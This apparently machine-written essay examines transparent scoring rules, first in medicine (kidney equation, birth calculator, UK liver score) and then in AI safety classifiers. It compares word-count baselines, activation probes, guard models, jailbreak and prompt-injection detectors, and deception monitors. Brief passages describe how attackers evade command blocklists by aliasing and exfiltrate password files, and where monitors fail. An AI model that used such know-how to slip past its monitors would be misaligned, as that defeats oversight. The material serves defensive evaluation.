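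This factor could delay a transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney once their filtration rate falls below 20. If two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives both of them 18 before any adjustment for race, a patient who is not Black qualifies, but a Black patient's result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so they don't qualify until their unadjusted result drops to about 17.

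Anyone who looked up the equation could see the race factor, but American medical organisations only began to reconsider it in 2019, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating kidney function and hearing from patients and clinicians. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's criteria, which included agreement with directly measured function and the consequences for patients. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation, refitted without race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* records that the national transplant network required hospitals to use a race-neutral equation from 27 July 2022. The rule covered only new registrations, so the network had to deal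 separately with Black patients already on the list.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* disputes that the factor was an error. It objects that the push for immediate adoption of the new equation left no room for debate, and that the new equation does worse on a test of calibration by group. An estimate of 75 meant about the same measured kidney function in Black patients as in others under the 2009 equation, but means quite different measured function in the two groups under the 2021 equation. The factor's critics answer that race is a crude category that clinicians assign inconsistently and that fits multiracial patients badly.

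People could see from the equation that race was a term and how large its effect was, so they could work out who would lose by it. But reading the equation could not settle the dispute over whether to keep the term, which depended on measurements of kidney function and a judgement about which errors matter most. How much the change matters also depends on how doctors use the estimate. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient*, which examined 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, found that the new equation made little difference to the dosing of diabetes drugs or eligibility for them.

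In 2007 an American research network published a calculator with a similar term. It estimated the chance that a woman who had had a caesarean could give birth vaginally next time. Its inputs were age, body mass index, previous vaginal births, the reason for the earlier caesarean, and race and ethnicity, according to *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than other women with the same history. If doctors had been quicker to move these women to surgery, its predictions would have reflected that habit, much as the pneumonia models' predictions reflected intensive care. Researchers outside the United States adapted the calculator without race and found that race had not been a significant input. The American version dropped race in 2021.

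*Automating Racism* examined how clinicians used the original calculator in 2019 and 2020. The researchers interviewed 17 obstetricians and midwives and 31 pregnant or recently pregnant women at four sites, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. Clinicians who applied a strict cut-off steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic women towards another caesarean. Some clinicians obscured how the calculator worked, so patients had to find out for themselves that race had lowered their score. The sample is small and can't show how common this was, but it shows that publishing a formula doesn't by itself make it transparent to the people it affects.

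### The liver score

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is a harder case because its parts are readable but its behaviour is not obvious. Since 20 March 2018, the health service has used it to offer most livers from donors who are brain-dead. It draws on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. An earlier score of disease severity needed only a few blood measurements. The new score is a subtraction:

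score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score receives the first offer. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, explains why this favours older patients, even though the young have more years to gain. Both halves of the subtraction count only the next five years, because longer follow-up data were not readily available. The following numbers are invented.

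| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without it | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Score | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 30 | 12 |

The older patient receives the liver, although the younger one would gain far more from it. About 85% of real patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first term in the subtraction is about 4.5 years for most groups. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a new liver, even though its designers justified it as a way to account for survival after the transplant.

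A patient group pointed out the effect on young adults in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The effect became widely known only in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She discovered the bias using an online calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. A modelling study in 2024 confirmed the pattern. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by liver charities, quotes the study's finding that some older patients below the minimum criteria for listing had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

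The score also put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, pointed out that if two patients were otherwise identical, the score predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer without a transplant. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The designers had fitted separate regressions to patients with and without cancer, and Narayanan and colleagues argue that this is why the fault went unnoticed for so long. Each regression looks reasonable by itself, and the absurdity appears only when someone runs the same patient through both.

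*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the designers simulated who would receive livers before the launch, using patients whose data had not been used to fit the models. Narayanan and colleagues think that, in retrospect, the results contained clear signs that the score would not do what its designers intended. The designers launched the score with the five-year limit despite having readable regressions, a suitable test and a written warning from patients.

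Readable regressions did make one later correction easy. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that the service updated all the estimates in October 2022, then set the term for being a hospital inpatient to zero in May 2023 after its monitoring committee discussed it. The age problem has taken much longer to correct. PSC Support complained in *NLOS*, its response to a draft official review in September 2025, that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. The draft recommended a simpler score, a calculator that patients and doctors could use, and an end to using age as an unadjusted term. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would follow.

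This doesn't prove that the old system was better. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new one saves more lives, but suspect that this is because it assesses need better or because allocation moved from regional to national. The official figures are less clear. Under the new system, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before.

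### Checking one prediction

In all these cases people had months or years to examine a rule. A nurse, doctor or content reviewer usually has to decide within minutes whether to trust one result, and the evidence that a readable rule helps them is much weaker.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions.

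The model added $350,000 to the predicted price of a New York apartment for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the predicted price was far too high, and measured how far each participant's own estimate was from that price. Participants who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at working out what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though copying them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who didn't.

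This happened in three of the four experiments. In the other, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights made no difference to how well they corrected it. The last experiment also tested a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people who saw the weights did about as well as those who didn't. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

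The participants were laypeople who earned between $1 and $2.50 for the task, so professionals who use the same score every day might do better. But *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) found a similar weakness in 457 American clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases, some of which came with predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Those predictions reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or about 9 points when the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, and the difference between these two drops was small enough to be chance. The explanations were heat maps for a black-box model, so the experiment doesn't show how clinicians would have done with a rule they could read.

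People also make mistakes when they work out a score themselves. The feverish patient with a NEWS2 total of 7 had a pulse of 112, which scores 2 points. A nurse who misread the chart and gave 1 point would get a total of 6, and the patient would get an urgent review instead of an emergency response. In *Calculating Early Warning Scores* (Prytherch and colleagues, 2006), volunteers scored sets of vital signs in a classroom and made fewer mistakes with a handheld computer than with pen and paper.

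A hospital can have a computer add up a score without making the rule harder to read, and software would also add up the points in a safety baseline. The remaining mistakes would be in the findings themselves, which a person can check only by looking at the command.

### Examining the rule at leisure

Before their experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at their model's weights, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed an apartment that would expose the fault. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Their participants could not use the weights this way, and seeing them made it harder to price an apartment.

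This difference favours a transparent baseline for safety classifiers, because nobody checks most of a classifier's decisions individually. Developers can give reviewers the whole rule and let them look for cases it will get wrong. When people review single decisions, such as in appeals from blocked users, the apartment experiments suggest asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and warning them when a case is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose both measures but had not yet tested either in a working system.

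Reviewers also need to run the rule. Reading the regressions did not reveal the liver score's problem with cancer, but a patient with no statistical training discovered its bias against the young by using a calculator. For the invented agent score, reviewers could apply the points to a month of real commands and see which ones it would block. They might find, for example, that it stops system administrators far more often than other users, which would be hard to guess from the three lines of points.

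Finding a fault doesn't mean that anyone will fix it soon.

| Fault | In use from | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Race in the kidney equation | 2009 | 2021 |
| Race and ethnicity in the birth calculator | 2007 | 2021 |
| Cancer patients' low priority for livers | March 2018 | October 2022 |
| Five-year limit in the liver score | March 2018 | Still awaiting a redesign in December 2025 |
| Untested change to the liver software | 11 September 2019 | 19 September 2019 |

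The software fault lasted eight days and unintentionally changed how many patients appeared by name when the system matched livers to people. The other faults lasted for years, partly because they were harder to recognise as faults. Many doctors thought the race terms made the formulas more accurate, and the designers of the liver score had chosen the five-year limit themselves. The people who lost most also had little power to change the rule.

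These cases probably make auditing look more successful than it is, since nobody can count the readable rules whose faults remain undiscovered. We also can't tell from them how long the same faults would have lasted in black boxes. An AI developer can change a rule much faster than a national transplant service. But a user whom a classifier wrongly blocks may be in much the same position as Sarah Meredith, who did not know that a score was deciding her case and had no way to appeal.

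## How safety classifiers compare with word counts and written rules

Researchers who predict patients' outcomes usually give the simple model and the complex one the same short list of findings. Safety classifiers start from raw text or from a language model's activations, so researchers need a different kind of simple model. Nearly all choose a word-count classifier, whose results range from far better than a guard model's to no better than guessing.

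When word counts do well in a comparison, the learned classifier may be weak, the test may be so easy that almost any method passes it, or the comparison may have been unequal, for instance because only one method had trained on similar examples. A developer would need to improve a weak classifier, replace an easy test or repeat an unequal comparison on equal terms, so the scores are of little use until someone works out which explanation applies.

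### Naive Bayes against probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes with Naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods of classifying text. Naive Bayes estimates how common each word is in harmful and in harmless training texts. It then scores a new text as though its words occurred independently:

log odds of harm = log (harmful texts / harmless texts) + the sum, over the words in the text, of log (word's frequency in harmful texts / its frequency in harmless texts)

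If "explosive" makes up 0.2% of the words in harmful texts and 0.01% in harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds of harm by 20. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the result is another additive score.

For each test, the researchers paired a collection of harmful requests with a collection of harmless ones, trained the classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. The probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes was between 84% and 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. Its lowest scores may be worse than they look, because some of the harmful collections are small. With 100 harmful texts and 500 harmless ones, a classifier that always answered "harmless" would be 83% accurate.

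The probes failed badly on collections they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on harmless requests from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the results for the largest model of each family.

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly requests wrongly flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
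|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

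In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would probably not have fixed this. A likely cause is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so their requests would have resembled the harmless training examples.

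A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless, whereas a probe that had learned to recognise harm would have cleared nearly all of them. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests to change their form, the probes cleared 83% to 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

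These probes were clearly weak, and the original test was too easy to reveal it. The training data was partly at fault because it did little to teach the probes that a request in the form of a harmful one can be harmless. Reading a different layer of the language model or replacing the probe with a small neural network made little difference. Wang and colleagues did not report how Naive Bayes did on the unfamiliar collections, so their results don't show that word counts would have done any better. But a developer who had run Naive Bayes first would have known that scoring 98% on this test was weak evidence of a probe's quality.

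### Tests that word counts can pass

Using word counts to check the test itself is now fairly common in research on probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this an explicit rule. A probe counts as evidence that a model holds some information internally only if it is more accurate than both a word-count classifier and always guessing the most common answer.

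An easy test can fail to distinguish even between versions of the same classifier. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) chose each probe's settings by testing the probe on held-out parts of the training data. With 100 examples of each class, every value tried for one setting gave an AUC of about 1, so the paper needed tie-breaking rules to choose among them. The choice mattered later on harder data. The paper used the same rules to tune the word-count classifier, which many comparisons do not do.

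*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows how much a harder test can change the result. On a broad set of texts, its word-count classifiers had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.987. On 70 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless texts, the same classifiers scored 0.535 to 0.567, barely better than guessing. When the researchers added matched pairs to the training data, the simple text classifiers scored between 0.865 and 0.955 on four sets of such pairs. The word-count classifiers had failed largely because their training data lacked examples of this kind, and the pairs evidently still contained enough verbal clues for them to learn from. On the 70 pairs, classifiers using the activations of three language models then did slightly worse than the retrained text classifiers, by margins small enough to be due to chance.

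Another way to make a test harder is to compare each attack with an almost identical conversation that lacks it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this for attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, and compares the probes with a word-count classifier.

The compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues audited had a related problem. In one of them, OmniCompliance, each case consists of a rule, a scenario and an outcome, and the outcome can give away the answer, for example by saying that a company received a large fine for violating privacy. Removing the outcomes lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the wording of the scenarios also gave the answers away. Even on AIReg-Bench, which experts had labelled, word counts had an AUC of 0.957, compared with the probe's 0.943.

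Sadhu and colleagues then built a test that can't be answered from the rule alone or the scenario alone.

| | Company deletes the records after 30 days | Company keeps the records for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: delete records within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule B: keep records for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

No score that adds separate points for the rule and the scenario can get all four cases right. Let a and b be the points for the two rules, d and k the points for deleting and keeping, and t the threshold for a violation. The two violations require a + k ≥ t and b + d ≥ t, so a + b + d + k must be at least 2t. The two compliant cases require a + d < t and b + k < t, so the same total must be less than 2t, which contradicts the first result.

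A word-count classifier that gives points to each word or phrase therefore fails this test however much data it has. The fast learned classifiers failed too. Sadhu and colleagues found that deleting or replacing the rule left the accuracy of every guard model and probe they tested unchanged. One guard model cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, yet barely changed its verdict when they swapped that clause for a permissive one. Only models that reasoned step by step avoided the problem. A classifier that ignored the rule could still score well on the easy benchmarks, so those benchmarks had hidden a serious weakness.

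### Narrow leads over word counts

The wording of a language model's replies can also reveal the correct label. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model abandons its position because the user disagrees. The user insisted on a false claim in some conversations and on an opinion in others. As a control, the researchers trained a TF-IDF classifier on the replies.

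| Model and type of conversation | AUC of word counts | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, false claims | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false claims | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The examples help explain the near-tie for Gemma. One reply where Gemma gave in began "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", while replies where it held firm began "Okay, I understand you disagree." The researchers also cut each reply to the part that best showed whether the model had given in, which probably made the wording more revealing. Each trial tested only about 100 conversations, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The 0.08 lead on Llama's opinions is better evidence that the activations contain information that the words don't.

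For a monitor, though, a tie on visible replies might be acceptable. If a developer can reliably tell from Gemma's wording that it has given in, they don't need access to the activations. A probe that only picks up the wording is a much bigger problem for Baez and colleagues, who wanted to learn how the model represents sycophancy internally.

A developer can also inspect the weights to see what a word-count classifier has learned. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) did this for a TF-IDF model that detects successful jailbreaks from the answers they produce. The strongest signs of a successful jailbreak, according to the weights, were phrases such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". These are common in any helpful set of instructions, and many successful jailbreaks don't contain them. Anyone who reads the list of phrases can see that the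 detector had learned to recognise advice rather than harm.

### A guard model outside its task

The largest published margin in favour of word counts comes from one of the least fair comparisons. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) report 93.4% accuracy for a TF-IDF classifier and 35.1% for ShieldGemma-2B, Google's small guard model. The test contained more than 2,000 prompts, a mix of harmless prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take control of an application.

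Their figures are easy to misread because harmless prompts are the positive case. The table converts them into the terms used for other classifiers. The middle row gives results for a pair of ready-made classifiers, one for toxic language and one for jailbreaks, that block a prompt if either flags it.

| Classifier | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 35.1% |
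| Toxicity and jailbreak classifiers | 50.6% | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| TF-IDF | 96.5% | 13.0% | 93.4% |

ShieldGemma let nearly every prompt through. The published rates imply that about two-thirds of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have been 67% accurate, slightly better than the two ready-made classifiers. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. The TF-IDF classifier separated attacks from harmless prompts well, but it also blocked about one harmless prompt in eight, which would be unacceptable in most products.

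The comparison is unequal because the TF-IDF classifier was trained on more than 28,000 prompts from the same corpus as the test, while ShieldGemma was not trained on that corpus. ShieldGemma was also designed to recognise harmful content, such as harassment or dangerous instructions. A prompt that tells an application to ignore its earlier instructions may contain no such content, so letting it through can be correct under ShieldGemma's policy but wrong under the one Rao and colleagues applied.

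The test was probably also easy. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data, but many attacks came from automated generators or published collections, where the same phrases often recur. The harmless prompts came from other sources. A word-count classifier could have learned to tell the sources apart, much as Wang and colleagues' probes apparently learned to tell questions from instructions.

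Many of a guard model's apparent errors can come from a mismatch between its policy and the deployer's. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes on the internal activations of three existing classifiers, which they left unchanged. The probes learned from examples that a language model had labelled under the deployer's policy, and the researchers reversed any verdict that the probes flagged as likely to be wrong. Across two data sets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe cases that the classifiers had missed. In the most improved case, agreement with the policy rose from 78.7% to 92.0%. ShieldGemma might also have blocked far more than 4.6% of the attacks if Rao and colleagues had given it some of their labelled prompts.

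A company with 28,000 labelled prompts and no budget for a large model would still reasonably prefer the TF-IDF classifier to an unmodified ShieldGemma for filtering these particular attacks. But the two methods were trained on different data and for different tasks, so the 58-point gap doesn't show that word counts are better than guard models.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful Polish text, offers a fairer comparison. Its developers trained a TF-IDF classifier and HerBERT, a Polish language model, for the same task, then tested both on their own validation data and on an outside collection called Gadzi Język. The table gives one average that counts every category of harm equally and another that pools all the decisions, which gives common categories more weight.

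| Test data and average | TF-IDF | HerBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, categories equal | 0.868 | 0.911 |
| Validation, decisions pooled | 0.883 | 0.959 |
| Outside data, categories equal | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| Outside data, decisions pooled | 0.642 | 0.778 |

The developers emphasise the small gaps between the category averages and conclude that the task depends largely on vocabulary. But HerBERT does considerably better on the pooled figures, especially on the outside data. The developers set the word-count classifier's thresholds on the validation data, so its results there are probably a little too high. Even so, the word-count classifier, which trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, achieved most of HerBERT's performance. Both were much less accurate on the outside data, where another Polish classifier, Sójka, averaged 0.619 across the categories.

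### Where word counts do much worse

Learned classifiers have clearly beaten word counts when the test texts differed from the training texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for urgent medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations in which an AI model uses tools.

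The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. The researchers also tried several word-count classifiers, and the best of them did significantly worse. Because they looked for a strong baseline, this is better evidence than a comparison with an arbitrary one.

The way the researchers made the training data may have widened the gap. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to signal high stakes, so the researchers used a word-count classifier to find the most revealing words and removed the examples that contained them. This was a sensible way to make the probes learn more than vocabulary, but it also removed clues that word counts depend on. A word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, so there were evidently many such clues. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" suggested high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" suggested low stakes.

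The word-count classifier was also at a disadvantage because its vocabulary came only from those 8,000 synthetic texts, while the probes used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a model already trained on an enormous amount of writing. A developer with real, labelled conversations could train both methods on them. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved the probes considerably, and a fair comparison would train the word-count classifier on the same examples.

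Their probes had learned more than vocabulary, but they still had some of the faults of a word count. One rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, too few for it to be the only safeguard.

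Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, took on the harder problem of detecting the moment in a language model's written reasoning when the model becomes likely to deceive someone. They placed four models in five situations where deception would help them: bluffing at cards, guiding someone through a maze, recommending investments, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. At chosen points in the reasoning, they generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they labelled that sentence a point of commitment.

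They trained classifiers on four of the situations and tested them on the fifth.

| Input to the classifier | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Word counts, latest sentence | 0.482–0.544 |
| Word counts, all reasoning so far | 0.470–0.530 |
| Activations | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention, meaning which earlier text the model draws on | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.701–0.755 |

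Word counts did no better than guessing, so vocabulary alone was not enough to pass the test. The design made that likely, because a sentence that commits a model to lying about a playing card shares few words with one about a car's faulty brakes. A developer who monitors a single kind of task could train on examples of that task, and word counts might then do better. The learned classifiers were also far from reliable, and even the one with the best AUC ranked an ordinary sentence above a point of commitment about a quarter of the time.

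Some of the labels are doubtful too. In the maze, Merrill and Srivastava count any move off the shortest route as deceptive, although the model may have made a mistake. Still, every method was scored against the same labels, and the activations consistently gave better results. This is some of the clearest evidence that a learned classifier can use information that a word count misses.

### Written rules for an agent's commands

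Written rules are more likely to work for agents, because a command names the program it will run and often the file it will change. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system of 170 written rules that checks each action before an agent carries it out. The system can allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. It lists the rules that led to the verdict, so a person can trace a mistake to a particular rule.

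A plain list of forbidden commands is easy to evade. For example, "rm" deletes files on many computers, but an attacker can store those two letters under another name and use that name. Yang's system rewrites commands to undo nine kinds of disguise before it applies the rules. It also looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to a website, because each step may look harmless by itself. An optional language model can judge ambiguous cases.

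On 300 scenarios, the rules gave the correct verdict 95.0% of the time and the correct level of risk 73.7% of the time. The high verdict score is weaker evidence because Yang both wrote the rules and assembled the scenarios, so the rules were almost bound to cover the dangers Yang thought to test. Four further rules, written to match made-up website names in the benchmark, raised the verdict score to 97.0%, but Yang sensibly excluded them from the main result.

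The rules were 96.7% accurate on a second set of 630 scenarios, and about 93% accurate on disguised commands. Yang built these scenarios separately but revised the rules before reporting the result, and says it is not a test on unseen cases. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the mistakes let a dangerous action through.

The results show that written rules can sort a wide range of commands after someone has revised them against examples. But the system has about 5,000 lines of code and took far more work than a points rule would. Its rules are also harder to understand as a whole, although a person can read any one of them.

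### Simply asking a language model

A developer can set up another baseline in minutes by asking a general language model whether a text is harmful. This method is easy to describe and very hard to beat, but it is not transparent. Wang and colleagues tried it with three of the models whose probes had failed on unfamiliar data. The models correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the requests in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The collections are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but the contrast with the probes is still striking. The models could recognise harmful requests, but their probes had not learned to use that ability.

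Prompted models can also beat specialised guard models, though the margin may depend on the threshold. Sadhu and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter language model on OmniCompliance without giving it any training examples. Its F1 score was 0.831, while four guard models scored between 0.094 and 0.265 at their built-in thresholds. Resetting the thresholds with ten labelled pairs, which had greatly improved WildGuard's F1, also raised Qwen3Guard's from 0.158 to 0.804, while the prompted model scored 0.817. The two models' AUCs were almost equal, at 0.908 and 0.901. Most of the prompted model's apparent lead over Qwen3Guard therefore came from Qwen3Guard's built-in threshold, which did not suit the task.

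The usual objection to prompted models is that they need too much computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads, while a probe needs about 16,000 if the activations already exist. The largest prompted models generally had the highest AUCs in their tests, but few developers would run one on every message. The savings in computation can justify deploying a probe that performs worse than a prompted model, but not a guard model that performs worse and needs about as much computation.

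The monitored model's own behaviour can also serve as a baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* compares it with classifiers that read the model's activations, and finds that the classifiers do no better at the same false-alarm rate. This baseline takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to respond anyway.

### What the comparisons have in common

The table sorts the main comparisons by the most plausible explanation for each result.

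| Comparison | Which did better | Most plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, familiar data | Probes, slightly | Easy test, which hid weak probes |
| Sadhu and colleagues, public benchmarks | Varied | Easy tests, which hid that classifiers ignored the rule |
| Baez and colleagues | Probes, slightly | Easy test, at least for Gemma |
| Rao and colleagues | Word counts | Unequal training and different tasks |
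| *Baszta* | Language model | Real lead on a task that depends heavily on vocabulary |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Probes | Real lead, probably widened by the training data |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Activations and attention | Real but modest lead |

Several of these results show that researchers needed word counts to know how good their classifier was, so the baseline has already proved useful as a check on the test. None shows that a word-count classifier would protect users better than a guard model trained well on the same examples. There is much less evidence for requiring the baseline before deployment, because fair comparisons between complete guard models and simple methods are rare.

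Fully transparent baselines are rarer still. Twelve of the works discussed here used word counts, and only Yang relied mainly on written rules. Merrill and Srivastava's word-count model could use up to 20,000 words and phrases, too many for anyone to check. One could turn such a model into a points rule by keeping the 20 most useful words and rounding their weights, then measure how much accuracy was lost. Judging by McKenzie and colleagues' list, the rule might add points for "crisis" and "emergency" and subtract points for "minor" and "whiskers". A reviewer could then question whether the word "whiskers" should lower a conversation's seriousness score.

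## What happens on unfamiliar data and against people who adapt

A guard model can do much better than a word-count classifier on one collection of texts and much worse on another. Learned classifiers often do badly on texts from new sources, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. Word-count classifiers can do even worse, and some of the clearest evidence of this comes from researchers who set out to show how good word counts are.

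### A lead that reversed

In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) built a jailbreak detector from simple statistical models. Their data were four collections of attacks, totalling 2,690 prompts, and about 59,000 harmless prompts. For each collection of attacks, they trained a separate model on counts of single words, using either logistic regression or boosted trees. The combined detector, also called MoJE, flags a prompt if any of these models assigns it at least a 50% probability of being an attack. For comparison, they also trained one logistic regression on all the data.

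On held-out prompts from the same collections, MoJE and the single logistic regression each caught 90% of the attacks, while Llama Guard caught 36%. All three had precision above 90%, so the word-count models weren't just flagging everything. The researchers then tested MoJE on three collections new to it, AART, AttaQ and XSTest. They then trained an extra model for each new collection and tested again.

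| Test data | Attacks MoJE caught | Attacks Llama Guard caught | MoJE's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 90.4% | 36.0% | +54.4 |
| AART, before retraining | 7.1% | 84.0% | −76.9 |
| AttaQ, before retraining | 0.0% | 84.6% | −84.6 |
| XSTest, before retraining | 0.0% | 78.2% | −78.2 |
| AART, after retraining | 94.0% | 84.0% | +10.0 |
| AttaQ, after retraining | 60.4% | 84.6% | −24.2 |
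| XSTest, after retraining | 47.3% | 78.2% | −30.9 |

The familiar collections were probably unfair to Llama Guard. More than a third of the attacks came from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, and such attempts may not break any rule on Llama Guard's list of risks. The new collections may have been unfair to MoJE, because Cornacchia and colleagues say they don't know what Llama Guard trained on, and it may have already seen that data. The margin on real traffic could lie anywhere between the margins on the familiar and new collections. A developer who tested on only one kind of data would have been confident about which method was better, and might well have been wrong.

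Retraining was quick because the researchers could add new models without changing the old ones. But it needed labelled examples of the new attacks, so somebody has to notice an attack before MoJE can learn to catch it. Retraining also made the new data familiar, so the results afterwards don't show how MoJE would do on the next new collection.

Each extra model also adds false alarms, because MoJE flags a prompt if any of its models does. On XSTest, its false positive rate on harmless prompts rose from 0% to 8.6%. Llama Guard had the same rate but caught far more of the harmful prompts. On BoolQ, a set of ordinary questions, MoJE's rate rose to only 0.04%. But 20 models that each independently flagged 0.5% of harmless requests would together flag about 9.5% of them (1 − 0.995²⁰).

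Learned classifiers also wrongly flag unfamiliar harmless requests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a word-count classifier and two small neural networks on harmless prompts that resemble prompt injections, including 872 from outside sources. All three flagged too many. Only the word-count classifier let the researchers see why. It gave large weights to words such as "disregard", "hidden" and "system", and it assigned a 72% probability of attack to a request to explain why a certain phrase is risky in a legal research tool. Anyone who read the weights could have predicted this kind of mistake, but it is hard to correct by editing them because real attacks use the same words.

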